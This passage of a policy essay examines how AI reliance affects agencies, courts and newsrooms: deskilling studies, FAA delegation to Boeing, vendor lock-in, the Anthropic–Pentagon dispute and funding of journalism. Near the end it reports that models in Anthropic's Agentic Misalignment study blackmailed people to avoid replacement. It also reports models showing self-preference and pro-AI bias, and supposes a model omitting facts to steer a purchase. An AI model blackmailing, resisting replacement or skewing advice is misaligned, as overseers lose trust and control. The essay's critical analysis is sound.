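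Rojas's conditions were that AI agents have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and that they run without a person only if the agency manages risk well, has analysed its networks and keeps a buffer zone between those networks and the outside world. He also wanted continuous monitoring, better products from vendors, and national regulation like that for railways and nuclear power.

Most of these conditions limit the damage an agent can do to a computer network. They would not reveal that an agent had misread an inspection report, because misreading one doesn't break any access rule. But Rojas was speaking about IT, and his remarks don't show that the department's food inspectors work this way.

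Other officials at the conference were more cautious. Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever does so is still responsible for the consequences. The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models, so that its staff can trust the output, and monitors those models continuously.

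According to Rojas, the Agriculture Department cut staff first and now has to use AI to make up for the loss. Other agencies might cut staff because AI has taken over the work. Restricting AI would protect expertise only where AI is causing the cuts. An office that had already lost its staff would lose the tool too. But AI can also make earlier cuts permanent. A shrunken office that keeps missing deadlines has a strong case for hiring, and that case weakens if a tool clears the backlog, even badly.

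Ordinary office use of AI probably can't make up for cuts on this scale. Gray Barrett of the State Department estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average. That is 5% of a 40-hour week, while the federal government lost about 10% of its staff in 2025. To save much more time, an agency would have to hand whole tasks over to AI or stop checking the results.

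### Polish doctors after three months with AI

The evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes mainly from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen, and the clinics used it on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

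The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years of experience.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so something else could have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), said the heavier workload might explain the result, as the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues say the increase came mainly from the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the clinics take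 more people from their waiting lists. The patients may therefore have differed in ways that the adjustments missed.

Another result suggests that lost skill is not the whole explanation. When the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than before it was introduced. The software should have made up for at least some lapses, so a change in patients or workload seems a simpler explanation, although the drop was small enough to be chance. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so the growths they missed were probably the less dangerous ones.

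*Augmentation or erosion* found no other study of clinical reasoning with direct evidence of lost skill, and a trial in Norway did not find the effect. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of similar software. It measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For experienced doctors the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate at the start.

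Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors still had the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once the tool is gone. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out lasting harm. Its result for experienced doctors is statistically compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. A Japanese study discussed by Pedersen and colleagues found that unaided detection did not fall over three years, but doctors also gain experience in that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

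If the decline fades, an agency could recover its skills after giving up a tool, as fallback capacity requires. But the Polish result would still be a problem for an agency that uses AI on most files and has staff check a few without it. Staff could do those checks worse than they did before the tool arrived, and the agency would be using the checks as its standard.

### From clinics to case files

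A bank examiner, like a doctor performing a colonoscopy, searches through a lot of normal material for a few faults and rarely finds out what she missed. But the doctor has to notice a growth in the moments it is on the screen, while the examiner can reread a page, ask a colleague or come back to it the next day. The examiner's skill may therefore hold up better.

Other differences suggest that examiners could lose more skill than the doctors did. The colonoscopy software only marks a spot, so the Polish doctors still did the rest of the job themselves. They also worked without the software in nearly half of their colonoscopies after it arrived. A language model can read the file, pick out the problems and write the report, so an examiner who uses one on every file gets very little practice.

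Most law clerks leave after a year or two, probably too soon to lose the skills they came with. The greater danger is that they won't learn to write a legal memo if AI writes all of theirs, and some will later become judges. Reporters who let AI read documents still interview people, so they might stay good at questioning a mayor but get worse at spotting an odd line in the city's budget.

Direct evidence from legal or regulatory work would be much better than these comparisons. In the Los Angeles experiment, law students checked debt cases more accurately with an AI assistant, but the experiment did not test how well they would work unaided after a year of using one. A court could copy the Norwegian design with its own staff, giving them similar sets of files before they have a tool, while they use it and after it is removed.

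In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors also found more polyps while the software was on. Once it was gone, they were not significantly better than at the start, even though an average of about 17 months had passed. The software helped them find polyps but did not clearly improve their ability to find them without it. However, they had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial and already found polyps more often than the experienced group, so they may have had little left to learn. The result may therefore not apply to a trainee examiner who has AI from the first day.

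### How the aviation regulator came to rely on Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, gave up part of its expertise without AI being involved. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work because its own staff is limited. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, only six of them senior.

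The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs to Boeing and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own staff. But it later delegated safety documents about MCAS that it had at first kept for itself. MCAS was new flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and false readings triggered it in both of the plane's fatal crashes. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

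The official inquiries differed in how far they blamed delegation itself. The committee's report, written by staff of its Democratic majority, concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight and public safety. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, took no position on whether delegation is desirable in general. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the experts' view that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is adequately involved. But the experts found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

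Delegation also made up for a shortage of staff at the FAA, much as AI is now supposed to do at the Agriculture Department. An aerospace analyst told FlightGlobal that the FAA had long struggled to hire and keep expert engineers. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, unions representing FAA staff warned against replacing early involvement in certification with later audits. They thought the audits were unlikely to find unsafe features. An agency that has AI write an assessment and then checks samples of the result is similarly replacing early involvement with later checks.

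The comparison has limits because Boeing's employees were checking their own employer's plane, while an AI company usually has no stake in a bank's rating.

### When the right to stop is worth nothing

The FAA has since shown that a regulator can take back work it has delegated. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the agency took over the final safety checks on each new 737 MAX in 2019 and on each 787 in 2022. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing did the checks in alternate weeks. In July 2026, after the inspectors and Boeing had reached similar findings, the FAA let Boeing resume all the checks.

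The FAA's takeover of the checks on the 737 MAX is some evidence against the premise that lost independence is hard to reverse. But the FAA took over only after two crashes, and checking that a finished plane is fit for delivery is a different job from judging a new design, which is where its knowledge had fallen short. In November 2026 the inspector general opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

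*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people who delegate work to AI may still keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Agencies that buy AI tools can usually cancel the contract, so they formally have the decision rights, but their options for replacing the tools are often weak.

In the office of 40 examiners described earlier, each examiner handles 30 files a year with AI, for a total of 1,200. By hand, each could handle 12. If the office gave up the tool, it would complete 480 files a year and fall behind by 720. It would need 60 more examiners to keep up. If they took two years to recruit and train, the backlog would by then be 1,440 files, more than a year's work for the enlarged office. The original 40 examiners would also have to train the recruits, and some of them might no longer be able to handle 12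 files a year by hand. A director with a legal deadline for each file would keep the tool even if she had come to distrust it.

The right to stop using an AI tool is useful only if an agency can rebuild its capacity to work without it before the delay does serious harm. A newspaper can drop its search tool immediately and publish fewer investigations, but a court has to rule on every motion, and patients are waiting for the drugs that the FDA reviews. If the law allows, an agency can gain time by doing the most important files by hand and delaying the rest. It can also switch to another model, as the FDA did with Elsa, but that helps only while an acceptable supplier remains.

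### Whether skills vanish or change

Defenders of AI use reply that skills have always changed with tools. Few bank examiners could quickly add up a long ledger by hand, and nobody wants them to spend time on it. On this view, staff who work with AI will get better at asking it the right questions and testing its answers. Some agencies already teach this. The State Department, for example, has added an AI module to its training for new foreign service officers.

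The argument works well for sums, because an examiner can check a total with a different program, but less well when checking a result takes the same judgment as producing it. An examiner who has read hundreds of loan files knows what they usually contain, so she notices when a summary leaves out the collateral. A colleague who learned the job from summaries might be better at using the tool and still not notice. Senior officials judge work they no longer do, but most of them did it earlier in their careers. Nobody yet knows whether people can learn to judge this kind of work without having done it.

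AI can also give small teams expertise that they couldn't otherwise afford. A local paper without a data specialist can use it to analyse the police budget, and a small regulator can read filings in languages that its staff don't speak. If they lose the tool, they are no worse off than before, unless they have since taken on duties that they can't carry out without it. If a legislature gives a five-person agency 200 more firms to supervise because AI can read their reports, the agency can't return to an earlier method if it loses the tool, because it never supervised those firms without AI.

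## Influence of AI suppliers over agencies and courts

An agency that cannot do its work without an AI tool is in a weak position to challenge the tool's supplier. If the agency also regulates that supplier, the supplier could use that dependence to win gentler treatment. That would be a new form of capture, in which an oversight body comes to favour the interests of those it oversees.

### What counts as capture

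George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic economic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries usually acquire regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. A licensing rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to each established firm but costs each customer very little. So the firms lobby for the rule and offer politicians votes and campaign money, while customers barely notice it.

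Stigler's account makes capture easy to allege, because many rules help both an industry and the public. Strict drug trials protect established companies from new competitors, but they also protect patients. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard of proof. An accuser must say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and show that decisions repeatedly shifted from that towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry sought this shift and plausibly caused it.

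In the same book, law professor James Kwak describes a less visible route, which he calls cultural capture. He argues that before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators adopted bankers' view of the world partly because they identified with bankers, respected their status and knew them socially. Such influence is hard to prove, because a regulator impressed by a banker's prestige behaves much like one persuaded by a good argument. An AI tool might spread an outlook without any social contact. If its drafts always presented AI rules as a burden on innovation, officials who wrote with it might come to agree, much as people's opinions shifted in the Cornell Tech experiments.

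Anyone who claims that a competition or privacy authority has been captured by its software supplier would have to show that the authority treats the company more leniently than it would have if it had bought from someone else. The purchase alone is not capture, even when the authority may have to investigate the company.

### Offers of a dollar or less

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchaser, agreed with OpenAI that each federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1, according to GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). Anthropic offered the same price, MeriTalk reported, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. FedScoop reported that OpenAI said agencies would have to pay or lose access after the year ended.

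Software suppliers often offer cheap trials. During the trial, staff write instructions for the model, test it on their own files and get used to it. They would have to repeat much of that work with another product, so the supplier can then charge more without losing the customer.

Prices have begun to rise. Will's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new agreement charges by use. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its $1 offer with usage-based pricing, at a 40% discount and with no minimum purchase. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) describes agencies as contending with their dependence on promotional prices, and cites the analyst firm Gartner's warning that usage-based charges are hard to predict. Google has kept its 47-cent offer, but only until February 28, 2027, according to Will's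 *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

GSA says its AI agreements have saved $1.4 billion on tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or roughly $400 each. If GSA measured the savings against the suppliers' normal prices, as discount schemes usually do, the figure is also roughly what agencies would have owed without the discounts.

HHS, the US health department, gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025. As Anthropic's $1 offer neared its end, the department planned to give the company a contract without competitive bids, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026) says the purpose was to keep Claude running for the department's workforce. This is decent evidence of a switching cost but not of capture, since avoiding an interruption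 is an ordinary reason to buy and the department planned a wider competition afterwards.

The suppliers also lobby the government they sell to. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House a document proposing that federal rules override state AI laws and that agencies adopt AI faster. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of a standard clause that GSA drafted for AI purchases, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Companies are entitled to do this, and they did it openly. No supplier is known to have threatened to withdraw a tool from an agency that was investigating that supplier, which would be much stronger evidence of capture.

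A change in an agency's decisions that favours an AI company does not by itself prove that suppliers influenced the agency. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake reviews. The FTC said it was following the President's AI Action Plan, and Rytr was not one of the government's main suppliers. Three months earlier, soon after the discounts began, the FTC had ordered OpenAI, xAI, Google's parent company and four others to explain how their chatbots affect children. Presidential policy therefore explains the Rytr decision better than leverage from suppliers does.

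### The dispute between the US government and Anthropic

In 2026 the government used its power as a customer against a supplier. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the dispute began.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage national security systems. He might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and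 compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

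Civilian agencies acted within days. The General Services Administration removed Anthropic's models from USAi, its shared AI platform. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Treasury, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs, NASA, and parts of the Commerce and Energy departments cut off some or all access to Anthropic's models.

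Several regulators did the same. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, ended all use. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, told staff to take Claude down. The NRC, which licenses nuclear reactors, refused a request to authorise a Claude model and later announced a general ban. HHS said it would disable Claude and told employees to identify what depended on it. An FDA contractor switched to a rival model, and the FDA switched its own tool, Elsa, to one as well.

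The order accidentally tested how much agencies depended on one supplier. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems within a week, which suggests that it could do without Claude in particular. The Pentagon's six-month timeline suggests that it had built Claude more deeply into its work. But neither the order nor the FDA's switch from Claude to Gemini tested whether agencies could work without any model.

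Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during military operations, but the evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had written the justification for it told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

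Lin also held that eight civilian agencies, including the NRC and the housing regulator, had acted unlawfully by ending their use of Claude on the President's order. She ruled differently on the SEC, HHS and three others because the record did not show that they had made final decisions. Agencies may still choose another supplier for lawful reasons.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon under the other law. Two of the three judges on the panel upheld the designation, writing that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in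 mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Government agencies differed in how they treated Anthropic. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) found that the Federal Communications Commission, another regulator, had placed orders for Claude in May and July. It also cites reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model. In a separate dispute that lasted weeks, the government restricted two of Anthropic's most powerful models, then lifted the restrictions, according to CBS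 News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

Thayer (2026), defending the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a serious argument that an important AI supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of its product. An oversight body can run into the same problem even when the supplier is not acting in bad faith. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests because of safety rules written for the general public. Lin found no sign of malice or negligence, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

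### When the government chooses its watchdogs' tools

Congress set up the SEC and the NRC to work with some independence from the President. Both restricted an AI tool within days of a presidential post on social media, for reasons unrelated to how useful it was to them. A President who can bring about such restrictions could also favour models that produce less criticism of his own administration. An inspector general investigating misconduct inside a department would then be using a tool chosen by the administration under scrutiny.

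A July 2025 executive order directs agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles" of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. These aims are reasonable, but the executive branch decides what counts as neutral, and suppliers have a reason to avoid offending it. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. There is no evidence that any supplier has softened its model's answers about the administration for this reason, though outsiders would find this hard to detect.

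### Courts and their legal publishers

Courts probably depend more on Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis than most agencies do on any AI company, since few judges could work at their present pace without the publishers' databases. This threatens independence less, because the publishers are rarely parties to the cases and sell to law firms on both sides, which gives them a commercial reason not to favour either.

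Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used Westlaw material to train a competing research tool. In February 2025 Stephanos Bibas, a federal judge in Delaware, held that this was not fair use under copyright law. Judges and lawyers in such a case can research the law on a database that belongs to one of the parties, though they can avoid this fairly easily by using LexisNexis.

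Switching publishers helps a court less when a party to the case is an AI company, because both publishers build on technology from Anthropic, among others. A law clerk could unknowingly research Anthropic's case against the Pentagon with a product that runs on Claude, although nothing suggests that anyone did. GSA's 2025 agreement with Anthropic also covered the judiciary. The executive branch, which is often a party in federal court, therefore negotiated terms on which courts could buy Claude.

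### How models treat their makers

A supplier could influence an agency through its model's answers, without making a threat. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested four widely used models with about 20,000 queries. In word-association tasks, the models linked positive words to their own names, companies and chief executives far more than to those of competitors. The preference disappeared when the models were tested through their programming interfaces (APIs), where they often did not identify themselves correctly. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor's, it favoured the competitor.

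The same preference affected how models rated job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. An official who asks ChatGPT to assess a complaint against OpenAI should therefore be concerned, although rating a product is quite different from weighing evidence of a legal violation. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025), a test of manipulative design in chatbots, also found that some models favour their developers' products.

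There is less evidence on how models answer questions about AI regulation, but an agency could gather its own. It could give a model the same complaint several times, changing only the name of the accused company, and compare the conclusions. To test for a bias against regulation in general, it could replace an AI rule with a similar rule for, say, medical devices.

### Owners who changed a chatbot's answers

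Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, provides the best-documented cases of changes made inside the supplying company. For a time in February 2025, its standing instructions were to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation, which xAI blamed on an employee. In May, Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Grok soon posted antisemitic messages, and xAI removed the instruction.

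The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By July 11, 2025, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly those on social issues. The same month, the programmer Simon Willison showed that the newest version sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and the Palestinians. Nobody had instructed the model to do this. xAI explained that the model could identify xAI as its maker and had searched for the company's view.

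These cases show that an owner can change a model's answers quickly, without retraining it or telling customers. People noticed because Grok posted in public and some of the changes were crude. An agency might not notice a slight change in how a model summarised complaints about its maker, unless the agency asked the model the same questions after every update. US agencies can buy xAI's products through GSA, but there is no evidence that the changes to Grok affected any agency's decision.

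### Whether a model could favour AI itself

A more speculative worry is that models might favour outcomes that extend the role of AI, whoever owns it. Suppose an agency asks a model whether to spend $2 million on inspectors or on an AI system, and gives it evidence that both would find the same number of violations. If the model chose the AI system far more than half the time, whatever the order of the options, it would be biased towards AI.

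Such a bias would not prove that the model had a goal. The model might have learned to favour AI from the text it was trained on, or from the way its developer trained it. Showing a goal would take further evidence, such as the bias growing when the model was given reason to think that its answer would decide the purchase, or the model leaving out facts that favoured the inspectors.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports that models recommend AI-related options disproportionately when people ask for advice, and overestimate salaries for AI jobs compared with similar jobs outside AI. Both tendencies were stronger in commercial models than in open ones. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025) found that models choosing between descriptions of products, films and research papers preferred the AI-written ones more than people did.

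There is some evidence of self-interested behaviour by AI models, but it comes from artificial situations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, and some resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. That experiment concerned a model's own survival, and the models are now out of date. It does not show that a model would distort a regulator's advice to create more work for AI in general.

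The bias could matter even without a motive behind it. If an agency asked a model each year which tasks to automate next, the bias would push it in the same direction every time, and each year the agency would have fewer experienced staff to disagree.

### Which claims of capture pass

No publicly known case of influence through an oversight body's AI tools meets all of Carpenter and Moss's conditions for capture. The changes to Grok come closest to meeting the condition of intent, since some were deliberate and altered its answers, but nobody has connected them to a decision by a regulator or court. The HHS contract shows that an agency can find it hard to leave a supplier, which gives the supplier only an opportunity for capture. Cultural capture through AI drafts is plausible and would be the hardest kind to detect.

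The dispute with Anthropic is much better evidence of pressure, but the pressure came from the government. Lin found deliberate retaliation, and regulators changed their tools because of it. This is political control, which can take away a watchdog's independence just as capture can.

To test for capture by suppliers, researchers could study agencies that both buy from AI companies and police them. They could compare how often such an agency opens cases against its suppliers and against similar companies it doesn't buy from, before and after it adopts the tools. The 2025 discounts make this practical because many agencies gained access at about the same time and a few companies supplied nearly all of it. But few AI companies are large enough to compare, and a small difference in the number of cases could change the result.

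## The press's financial dependence on AI companies

Agencies, courts and news organisations all pay AI companies for tools, but news organisations also receive grants, free software and licence fees for their articles from these companies. A newspaper that accepts the grants or fees gets part of its income from companies it has to cover. The same companies increasingly influence how many readers it reaches, because search summaries and chatbots can answer a question without sending anyone to the newspaper's website.

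### Licence fees and lawsuits

In a typical licensing deal, an AI company pays to use a publisher's articles when its chatbot answers questions, and the publisher can build products with the company's technology. Even the biggest fees are small relative to the publishers' revenue. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, has signed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*. That is at most 0.6% of News Corp's revenue, which was about $8.5 billion in its 2025 financial year. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, or nearly 1% of the paper's revenue. The fees are a larger share of profit, because licensing an article that has already been published costs almost nothing.

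Publishers have also brought around a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI since the end of 2023, with the Times in the lead, and about six against the AI search company Perplexity. The Times is suing both companies over its articles while Amazon pays for them. Amazon's payments help the Times argue that its articles have a market that unlicensed copying would damage. A lawsuit can also end in a deal, as when the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement with the company.

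Suing an AI company gives a newspaper a financial stake in its coverage of that company, just as a licensing deal does. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, would benefit if judges and readers came to see AI training as theft, so its coverage of OpenAI deserves the same caution as coverage by an outlet that OpenAI pays.

### OpenAI's grants

Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, describes OpenAI as the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) counts $25 million in cash that OpenAI has given US newsrooms in the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google has given. OpenAI distributed the money through its People First AI Fund and two nonprofits, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, both of which have employed Tofel as a consultant.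 The total excludes several large one-off gifts that would make it considerably higher.

OpenAI's $25 million is little more than a tenth of 1% of the revenue US newspapers took in from advertising and circulation in 2022, which the Pew Research Center estimated at about $21 billion. But a grant can make a difference to a small newsroom. OpenAI gave the American Journalism Project $5 million in cash and $5 million in product credits in 2023, and the project made grants to 31 local news organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). Even if the project passed on all the cash, the average grant would have been about $160,000, enough to employ one or two reporters for a year.

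In July 2026, OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project another $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits over two years. In September, it added $10 million to Lenfest's AI fellowships, half of it in credits (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Newsrooms can spend the credits only on OpenAI's products, not on reporters' salaries, and their staff then get used to those products, much as federal agencies did during their $1 trials.

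An OpenAI executive told Axios that the company sees these partnerships as part of its mission, not a commercial necessity. Tofel thinks OpenAI almost certainly treats them as marketing that helps sell its products and may soften demands for regulation or taxes. He points out that OpenAI spent about as much on one congressional primary in Manhattan as it has given newsrooms through Lenfest.

He also expects the money to stop, as it has before. Google and Facebook each promised $1 billion for news over three years, in October 2020 and February 2021, while governments were threatening to regulate them. *Journalism Zero* (Brown and Jaźwińska, 2025) describes how both companies then retreated. Facebook declined to renew its news licences in 2022 and the next year blocked news in Canada in response to the country's Online News Act. Google threatened to remove links to Californian news sites over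 a proposed state law. In these cases the companies were pressuring legislators, not punishing an editor for a story, but newsrooms still lost money or readers.

### Lost search traffic

Publishers could lose more from falling traffic than they gain from licence fees. By May 2025 visits from search engines had fallen sharply for many of them, and chatbots were sending them hardly any readers. Brown and Jaźwińska cite an estimate by TollBit, a marketplace for publishers and AI firms, that AI search tools send 95.7% fewer clicks to websites than ordinary Google search does. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. Some of that gap may exist because Google shows summaries for questions that are easy to answer in a sentence.

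Suppose a local news site depends on advertising and gets 40% of its visits from search. If half of those search visits disappear, the site loses a fifth of its traffic and probably a similar share of its income. A licence fee worth 1% of revenue would barely help. This can happen without anyone at Google threatening the site's editor or even knowing that the site exists. But as the site gets poorer, it becomes harder for it to refuse a grant or risk losing one.

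AI companies also need the reporting that newsrooms produce. OpenAI says that as of February 2026, people in the United States were asking ChatGPT for local news about a million times a week. ChatGPT can answer those questions well only if someone reports the news.

### Thirteen newsletters paid for by OpenAI

In January 2025, OpenAI made an unusually close deal with Axios, an American news company that specialises in short newsletters, agreeing to fund new local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville for three years. In 2026 the two companies added nine more newsletters, for a total of thirteen. Axios (2025) noted a precedent from 2019, when Google paid the newspaper chain McClatchy to set up three local newsrooms.

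CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms of OpenAI's deal with Axios. OpenAI pays enough to cover the start-up costs, including staff and technology, and gives Axios employees free credits for its tools. In return, it may train its models on the coverage that Axios publishes for free. Neither company would disclose how much OpenAI is paying or whether Axios has given up its right to sue. The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* considers the lack of an answer about the right to sue more serious, because local newspapers are suing OpenAI over this kind of training. Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a coalition of newsroom groups, objects that such a deal helps only the publisher that signs it.

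Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, once criticised "the welfare-state mentality of companies begging OpenAI and Google for money", according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). He now describes Axios's own deal with OpenAI as a sale at a fair price. The contract contains nothing about editorial independence because, he says, both sides took it for granted. He thinks readers should decide for themselves whether Axios's coverage favours OpenAI.

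Readers can take Axios's deal with OpenAI into account only if they know about it. Axios discloses the deal in stories about media deals but not in most of its other coverage of OpenAI, according to CJR. The disclosure in its July 2026 story about the American Journalism Project said that OpenAI can access part of Axios's archives, helps fund local launches and provides some AI tools. It also said that Axios has editorial independence, but it did not mention that OpenAI can use Axios's stories for training.

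Axios's local newsletters have more than two million subscribers but still lose money. VandeHei told CJR that it would be "a great success" if each city made a profit within five years. OpenAI's funding lasts only three years, so Axios may then have to cover the losses itself, close some newsletters or seek more funding, most obviously from OpenAI.

### Money from the AI safety movement

Some funders other than AI companies also have an interest in how journalists cover AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the movement that worries about catastrophic risks from AI, has pledged $10 million for AI coverage by the end of 2027, according to Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. Its first grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million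 for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Tarbell also trains journalists for three months and places them in newsrooms for nine months. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review among past hosts.

Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, 89% of it from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also invested in the company. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) cites such connections to argue that groups warning about AI are less independent than they seem.

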